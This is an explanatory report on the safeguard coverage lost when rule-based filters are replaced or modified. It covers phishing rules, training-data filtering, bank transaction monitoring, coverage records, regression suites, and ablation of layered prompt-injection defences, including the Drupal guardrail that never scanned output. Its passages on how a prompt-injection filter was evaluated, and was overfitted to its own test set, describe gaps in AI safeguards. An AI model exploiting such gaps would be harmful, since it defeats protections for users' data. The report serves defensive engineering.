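| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| PDF asking the reader to phone a scammer | 756 | 9 | 31 | 0 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 | 66 | 740 | 16 |

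The human and generated rules both had a precision of 98%, but the generated rules found only about a fifth as many malicious emails. Two of the 11 rules account for most of the gap. The generated rule for Coinbase was broader than the human one.

These 11 human rules caught 2,428 malicious emails that no other rule in Sublime's collection caught. The generated rules together caught at most 740 malicious emails, so if Sublime had replaced the human rules with them, at least 1,688 malicious emails would have got past all its rules.

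Bertiger and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the human rule writers knew about many attacks of each kind and the system had only one email. But a team that asks a language model for a new rule after each incident gives it just as little information.

Bertiger and colleagues' scoring method can make a narrow rule look better than a broad one. It averages the share of flagged emails that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and caught by no other rule. The generated rule for fake voicemail notifications found 6 malicious emails and scored 0.917, while the human-written rule found 304 and scored 0.826. They left missed malicious emails out of the score because these are very hard to count.

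At Sublime, a match usually leads to review by a model or an analyst instead of an automatic block. This makes a broad rule less harmful, but its extra catches count only if the reviewer also recognises them.

### The case for retiring the rule

There are good reasons not to keep a rule for its accidental catches. They are arbitrary, since the digit rule stops a 13-digit bank account number but lets through a 12-digit one that is just as sensitive. They are usually undocumented, so other teams can't plan around them, and an engineer may remove them with a small change. They also come with false alarms, which in this case block more than a thousand replies a week. They can be unfair, as with the C4 word list, which removed pages in African American English far more often than pages in White-aligned English. If bank account numbers deserve protection, a check that covers all of them is better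 than a card rule that happens to stop some.

Removing rules has helped in preparing training data. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built a training set of 6.3 trillion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl. The team began with a standard set of hand-written rules and a statistical filter trained on Wikipedia and books. In a sample of 13 web snapshots, these filters removed 424 billion of 1,804 billion tokens. A learned classifier that scores the educational value of text rated 23 billion of the removed tokens as high-quality, which was 18% of all the high-quality text in the sample.

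To find out whether this mattered, they trained language models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, varying which pages the filters applied to. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

| Filters applied to | MMLU | Average of other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No pages | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only pages not rated high-quality | 57.5 | 60.6 |

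Su and colleagues chose the last option. Compared with filtering everything, it raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points and lowered the average of the other benchmarks by 0.3 points. Each figure comes from a single model, so the smaller differences may be chance. The extra high-quality text was also useful in itself, because developers of large models are running short of it.

NVIDIA kept the rules for text that the classifier did not rate high-quality, which was about 95% of the text the rules had removed. In effect, a page is now removed only if it fails both the rules and the classifier, so anything that the rules used to catch by accident on well-written pages comes back. This could include a clearly written page of somebody's private details. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether such a loss occurred.

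Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it, some with a single rule and one with a full set of rules plus a learned filter. They then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample.

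Mohri and colleagues predict that this could hold for a collection of 240 trillion tokens once a developer spends about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations on training. This is a long extrapolation from their largest sample, which had 10 billion tokens. Their main measure was how well a model predicts the text in three other collections, including C4 and a set of educational pages. A model could improve on this measure and still memorise phone numbers or learn to write scams. Their results therefore give a reason to stop filtering for quality, but a developer who relies on the same rules to keep out private or dangerous text would need separate evidence before dropping them.

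### Must a new system reproduce the old alerts?

Banks face this dispute more directly. The law requires them to watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Traditionally, a bank's software applies fixed rules, such as a threshold for cash deposits, and investigators review the resulting alerts. Banks that switch to learned models have to decide what to do about alerts that only the old rules would have raised.

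*What is parallel testing*, a guide from Abrigo, which sells software to banks, recommends running the old and new systems side by side. It says their alerts should match closely once the new system is tuned, and the bank should explain, document and resolve any differences before switching. It also acknowledges that a difference may reflect better coverage of risk.

The Wolfsberg Group (2025), an association of large international banks, disagrees in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*. It states that the new approach "is not aimed at replicating the legacy approach" and may miss some things that banks used to consider suspicious. In its view, the old rules flagged activity indiscriminately and produced many reports of little use to the police. They also date from a time when banks relied almost entirely on automated alerts, whereas banks now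 have trained staff and specialist analysts who find suspicious activity in other ways. The group calls running both systems in parallel "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment" and prefers to test the new model on historical data.

The Wolfsberg Group still sees some value in comparing the systems. If a bank already rates the quality of its reports, it should review the good reports that came from the old system and that the new one would miss. If it expects other controls to catch those cases, it should confirm this before completing the switch. The group also recommends combining rules with learned models instead of relying on models alone.

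Its members have an obvious interest in this position, because they pay for the investigators and the testing. But the argument about quality is sound. If most of the old alerts were worthless, requiring the bank to reproduce them would preserve the problem it is trying to solve.

New York's transaction monitoring regulation, Part 504, does not settle the dispute. It took effect on 1 January 2017 and requires banks to certify their compliance every year (Arnold & Porter, *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation*, 2017). The text published by Justia, current to March 2024, requires end-to-end testing before and after a bank introduces a monitoring system. Where relevant, the tests must cover detection scenario logic, model validation, and the system's inputs and outputs. Banks must also keep reviewing whether their rules and thresholds are still relevant, and have procedures to control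 and audit changes. Nothing in the monitoring section requires a new system to raise the same alerts as the old one. A bank could therefore retire a rule under Part 504, but it would struggle to justify the switch without testing what the new system produces.

Federal regulators have recently moved closer to the Wolfsberg Group's position. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 general guidance on models and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, which the Wolfsberg Group had cited in support of innovation. According to *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, another federal bank regulator, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face criticism solely for not following it.

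In April 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, also proposed a rule that examiners should not substitute their own judgment for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* reports that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. FinCEN also encourages banks to consider machine learning, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

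### Choosing what to lose

On bank monitoring, Abrigo and the Wolfsberg Group disagree mainly about how much justification each lost alert needs. Abrigo wants an explanation for every difference, while the Wolfsberg Group is concerned only with lost alerts that would have led to a good report. Both would have the bank review the old system's alerts before switching it off.

The best reply to the case for retiring a rule is that a team should choose what coverage to lose before the switch instead of discovering the loss afterwards. The objections to accidental coverage are often right, and a team may reasonably give some of it up. In the card example, the company could decide that sparing about 900 customers a week from a blocked reply justifies leaking 45 bank account numbers. It could then add a check for those numbers or warn the staff who handle fraud. If it deleted the rule because of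 the model's excellent card scores, it would have no reason to take either precaution.

A team can't decide whether to accept a loss of coverage it doesn't know about, and some harms are too rare to appear in any practical test. This is a reason to narrow a rule before deleting it, and to keep it ready to switch back on. It doesn't justify keeping every rule forever, since the same argument would apply even to a useless rule.

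Someone other than the people who built the new filter is also better placed to accept the loss, because the builders usually want to launch it. The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to agree in advance on how much suspicious activity a model may miss, and wants senior management to accept any change in what the bank will report. In the card example, the equivalent would be for a manager responsible for customers' data to compare the 45 bank account numbers with the 900 blocked replies before approving the switch.

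## Keeping a record of coverage from version to version

Developers keep changing a filter after the switch by editing prompts, moving thresholds and upgrading models. A team might allow each update to lose at most 1% of the harmful messages that the previous version caught. Twenty updates could each pass that check and together lose about 18% of the filter's original coverage, because $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$. The team has to compare each version with a fixed starting point, as well as with its predecessor, to notice this loss.

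### The coverage record

A team can set a fixed baseline by keeping a *coverage record* with an entry for each rule. The entry gives the rule's stated purpose, the types of harm it turned out to catch, the component that now covers each type, and a test that confirms that coverage. It also lists every loss of coverage the team has accepted, with the reason and the person responsible.

Suppose the company in the card-number example replaces its digit rule with the language model plus the narrowed rule, which blocks 13 to 19 digits only if they pass the card checksum. The old rule's stated purpose was to block payment card numbers. Its entry could look like this:

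| The old rule caught, per week | What covers this now | Test | Accepted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 payment card numbers | The model and the narrowed rule, which together block 920 | 30 made-up messages for each of the two filters. Expected result: block | None |
| 100 device and identity numbers | The narrowed rule, because these numbers use the card checksum | 30 made-up messages with valid checksums. Expected result: block | None |
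| 50 bank account numbers | Nothing reliable. The narrowed rule blocks about 5 by chance | 30 made-up messages that fail the checksum. Expected result: allow | 45 a week. Reason: the old rule would block at least 900 more harmless messages. Owner: the manager responsible for customers' data |

The row on device and identity numbers is probably the most useful, because an engineer can't tell from the narrowed rule's code that phone identifiers depend on it. If a stricter version of the rule no longer covered them, this row's test should fail before the change goes live.

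The test for bank account numbers documents a known gap, so it passes when these messages get through. If a later version starts blocking them, the test will fail and the team will know to update the record. The weekly figure also matters, because the manager might no longer accept the loss if 500 bank account numbers a week began to get through.

A test needs at least roughly thirty messages of each type. If a filter used to catch every message of some type and now misses one in ten, there is only a 4% chance that it will catch all thirty and the loss will go undetected.

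### Recording what the old rule does

A team can find out what the old rule catches by shadow running and reviewing the disagreements. Programmers have an older technique for code that nobody fully understands, which Michael Feathers called a *characterisation test* in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). The test records what a program does before anyone changes it, rather than checking whether that behaviour is correct.

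Feathers's recipe, which ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes from the book, deliberately starts with a wrong guess. For the digit rule it would work like this:

1. Give the rule a message that contains a phone's 15-digit IMEI number.
2. Write a test that expects an impossible result, such as "unknown".
3. Run the test. It fails and reports that the rule blocked the message.
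4. Change the test so that it expects "blocked", and name it "blocks phone identifiers".
5. Repeat with another kind of message.

When a filter has only two possible verdicts, the team hardly needs to guess the result before running the rule. It can run the rule on thousands of saved messages and store the results. Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* calls this approval testing and recommends it as the fastest way to get tests around existing code. Saving the messages is more urgent than saving the rule, because the messages it blocked may be gone after a month, while an old regular expression usually survives in the company's code archive and can be run again years later.

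In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers recalls fixing a bug as a beginner and getting complaints from users who had relied on the behaviour he removed. He concludes that, in a way, a system in production "becomes its own specification". Taken literally, this would require a new filter to reproduce every stored verdict, including all of the old rule's false alarms. So someone has to label the stored messages as harmful or harmless. Feathers advises leaving a test in place while nobody has decided whether the behaviour is a bug, and a team can likewise keep messages it is unsure about without letting them delay a release.

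### From past catches to a regression suite

The labelled messages form a *regression suite*, a fixed collection of cases that every new version must still handle correctly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of ability should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, while a system should pass almost all of its regression suite, so that any drop signals a fault. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures and moving tasks into the regression suite once the system handles them reliably.

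A test suite for a filter needs harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, re-ran six versions from the history of a filter built in their research group. The filter looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads. One version introduced a fault that inserted "unknown" markers between the words one of its classifiers received. On the group's 25,000 test prompts, recall rose from 90.8% to 97.8%, so the fault would have looked like an improvement on a suite made up only of attacks. But the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocked also rose, from 43% to 65%.

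Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a guide for companies that use its programming assistant Claude Code, recommends running the test suite whenever the assistant's instructions change. After each incident, the team responsible for it adds a permanent test to the suite. The guide gives an invented example from an insurance company. One line of the instructions tells the assistant never to log the full contents of requests or responses. An employee deletes the line to save space, because two other safeguards already keep any field marked as personal data out of the logs. The assistant then writes code that logs an entire response. None of the response's fields is marked as personal data, so the code passes the company's policy check, but one free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number. A separate test for logged responses fails, and the line is restored.

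Like the digit rule, the deleted line covered more than its apparent purpose. The test caught the loss because it checked the behaviour, "no response body in logs", rather than the fields somebody had remembered to mark.

### The Claude Code report of April 2026

Coverage can also disappear when a team adds something. From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

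On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

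The remaining change was a new line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write a lot, so the line limited text between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it with the new model on 16 April.

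While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The report leaves out the evaluation's name and whether the 3% is in percentage points. InfoQ concludes in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* that the original evaluations were too narrow, which seems right because Anthropic found the drop only after widening them.

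The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the overlapping faults of August 2025, when it removed a workaround. It has since announced these measures:

- a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes
- continued ablation, line by line
- new tools for reviewing and auditing changes to the prompt
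- a check that instructions written for one model apply only to that model
- for any change that might make the model less capable, a *soak period* (a time of limited use before full release), a broader suite and a gradual rollout
- more staff on exactly the version that customers use

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instruction stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. One user's account is weak evidence, but a team that stores the exact prompt with each version can check such claims.

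This loss was unrelated to filtering and happened without anyone removing a safeguard, so a team that consulted its coverage record only before deleting a rule would have missed it. The tests need to run after every change, even one that only adds a sentence about the length of replies.

### Removing one component at a time

According to Anthropic, the length instruction caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Line-by-line ablation can find that kind of fault, because if two lines cause harm only together, removing either one fixes it. But ablation can miss protection that filters provide, because their coverage often overlaps. If either of two filters is enough to stop a message, removing just one changes nothing.

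For two filters $A$ and $B$ and the harmful messages $H$, the losses are:

$$\text{without }A:\ (A\cap H)\setminus B \qquad \text{without }B:\ (B\cap H)\setminus A \qquad \text{without both}:\ (A\cup B)\cap H$$

In the card example, removing the narrowed rule loses 20 card numbers a week, removing the model loses 120, and removing both loses 920. The other 780 don't appear in either single test because both filters catch them. If both filters caught exactly the same numbers, neither single test would show a loss. One engineer could then delete the rule as redundant while another deleted the model's instruction for the same reason, each relying on a correct test result.

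Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so testing the rocks one at a time suggests that neither broke it. Mueller is writing about the internal parts of neural networks. He says researchers have yet to demonstrate this exact case in a large language model, but have found a related one, in which a part acts only when another is missing. Filters that run in sequence often behave like this. If the first filter blocks every leaked password, the second logs no password catches and looks unnecessary.

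Results from other kinds of software show how large the overlap can be. *NoeVera* (2026) describes a system that combines several search methods with simulated experiments. Removing any one component lowered its overall score of 0.80 by at most 0.03, while replacing the way they all work together lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a study of labelling satellite-style maps, removing four components one at a time accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. The researchers suspect that the components compensate for each other, but they never trained a model with all four removed and had only one run per version. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) counts a clean ablation among the strongest signs of a credible evaluation, but warns that it doesn't show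 that the components are independent.

If each filter judges messages on its own and any of them can block a message, the team can work out the effect of removing any combination of filters without testing each combination separately. The team runs every filter on every test message and stores the verdicts separately. With ten filters, there are 1,023 possible combinations to remove, but ten verdicts per message are enough to work out the effect of each. For each type of harm, the coverage record should list every filter that covers it, so that nobody removes the last one by mistake.

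In a *cascade*, where one filter passes only its uncertain cases to the next, the team has to run the whole system again to see what removing a filter changes, and the result depends on how they remove it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied a prompt-injection filter that sends uncertain prompts to a classifier, and they switched the classifier off in three ways. When the prompts it would have judged went on as if allowed, 674 of the 25,000 decisions changed. When those prompts stayed unresolved, which normally means that the filter blocks them, 135 changed. When the filter used its own emergency procedure for a missing classifier, 12 changed.

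They also left the classifier running but replaced all its answers with "malicious" in one version and "harmless" in another. The two versions differed on 152 prompts, all attacks, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than 152 decisions. Of the 19 layered defences they surveyed, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating a component to measure its value. Only one of those evaluations fully stated what happened to the inputs that the missing component would have received.

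### Reference sets at Meta

In June 2026 Meta described how it keeps a model-based classifier from drifting. The classifier labels Meta's stored data so that privacy controls apply to the right items. A field called "age", for instance, may hold a person's age or the time limit on a temporary file. Rules classify about 85% of cases, and a language model classifies the rest. Meta turns the model's stable decisions into new rules, which is the reverse of replacing rules with a model. A new rule can also lose coverage, so the same precautions apply.

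Meta scores every version against a frozen set of examples with human-reviewed labels. If a label changes, Meta keeps the old one on file. Scoring on the frozen set once revealed that an attempt to tune the system had moved it away from the privacy policy. The change had looked like an improvement because Meta had been scoring the results against the same model's earlier labels.

A new rule also has to pass a series of *regression gates*, checks that stop a release if something has got worse. Meta tests the rule on reviewed examples that weren't used to write it, then runs it in shadow mode. A person has to approve any rule that could reduce the protection of sensitive data. One broad rule let the system decide a larger share of cases without the model, but in shadow mode recall fell for one sensitive type of data. Meta noticed because it tracks recall for each type, and it narrowed the rule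 before release. Meta reported this itself and didn't give the size of the fall, but it is a rare published example of a team catching a loss of coverage before it reached users.

Meta also found a bug that kept some rules from being applied. The language model handled those cases instead, so nothing visibly broke. The team noticed the problem because the share of cases decided by rules had stopped growing, even though new rules were still being added.

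### A filter that never scanned anything

A filter that silently fails to run leaves a gap if there is no fallback. Drupal, a free program for running websites, has an AI add-on that includes a filter based on regular expressions. A ready-made package sets up four such filters, for email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and international bank account numbers. According to Drupal's description, the package blocks personal data both in what users type and in what the AI answers.

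In March 2026, ajv009 reported in *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult* that the filter had never checked the answers. The function for outgoing text always returned "pass" without checking the text. According to a comment in the code, this filter "only processes input, not output", but the package assigned it to both. An administrator who checked the settings would have found all four filters switched on, and a test message with a card number would have confirmed that the input side worked.

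*Issue #3580690 by ajv009* describes the repair, which applies the pattern to outgoing text and adds tests for both incoming and outgoing text, including one with a card number. *guardrails system*, a guide for developers, dates the fix to version 1.3.5. The repaired filter still let through any answer the AI sent piece by piece as it wrote, which is how many chatbots work. Version 1.4.0 added filters for such answers, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal AI 1.4.0 Adds Streaming Guardrails, Failover Support, and New Developer Tools*.

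A coverage record based on Drupal's settings would have listed the filter as protection against leaked card numbers. Each row of the record therefore needs a test that sends a harmful message through the complete live system, in the direction a leak would travel, and confirms that the system blocks it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş offer an automatic check for a related fault, in which a component works but its verdicts have no effect. The check overwrites the component's verdicts with a constant. If the system's decisions get no worse, the component wasn't contributing. They tried this on simulated cascades in 42 set-ups, each time breaking the link that let a "harmless" verdict release a message. The check found the fault in all 42. Comparing overall results with those of the unbroken version found it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy found it in none, because the classifier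 was working.

### What the tests cost

If every incident adds a test and nobody ever removes one, the suite becomes slow and expensive to run, especially when the filter is a language model. It also becomes unreliable. If a model handles each case correctly 99% of the time, all the cases in a suite of 200 will pass in only 13% of runs. Lowering the pass mark to 98% would allow four failures, and all four could involve bank account numbers. A better solution is to rerun the failed cases and set a separate pass mark for each type of harm.

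Test suites also become outdated as products, message formats and attacks change. Anthropic found that maintenance worked best when a dedicated team looked after the testing software and the product teams wrote most of the tests. A team can drop tests for a product that no longer exists, but it should note the reason in the coverage record, or a later engineer may mistake the gap for an oversight.

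A collection of past catches contains the data that the filter is meant to protect. It is safest to replace real details with made-up ones, but the replacements must keep whatever property triggered the filter. If the company replaced the real phone identifiers in its tests with random numbers, most of those numbers would fail the card checksum, and the tests would show a loss of coverage that hadn't happened.

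The most serious problem is that developers start to fit the filter to the test. When a case fails, the quickest fix is to add that exact case to the prompt. The test then passes, but similar messages still get through. On its developers' own test set, the prompt-injection filter caught 80.7% of attacks and blocked 4.2% of harmless texts. On an independent set, it caught 31.2% of attacks and blocked 18.0% of harmless texts. Some of its hand-written conditions targeted patterns from the program that had generated most of the developers' test set, and the memory of known attacks in early versions contained entries from that set.

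Developers can end up fitting a filter to the test cases they see. A team can guard against this by hiding part of the test suite from them and regularly adding newly reviewed messages to both the hidden and visible parts. If the visible cases keep passing while the hidden ones begin to fail, the filter is probably being overfitted to the visible cases.
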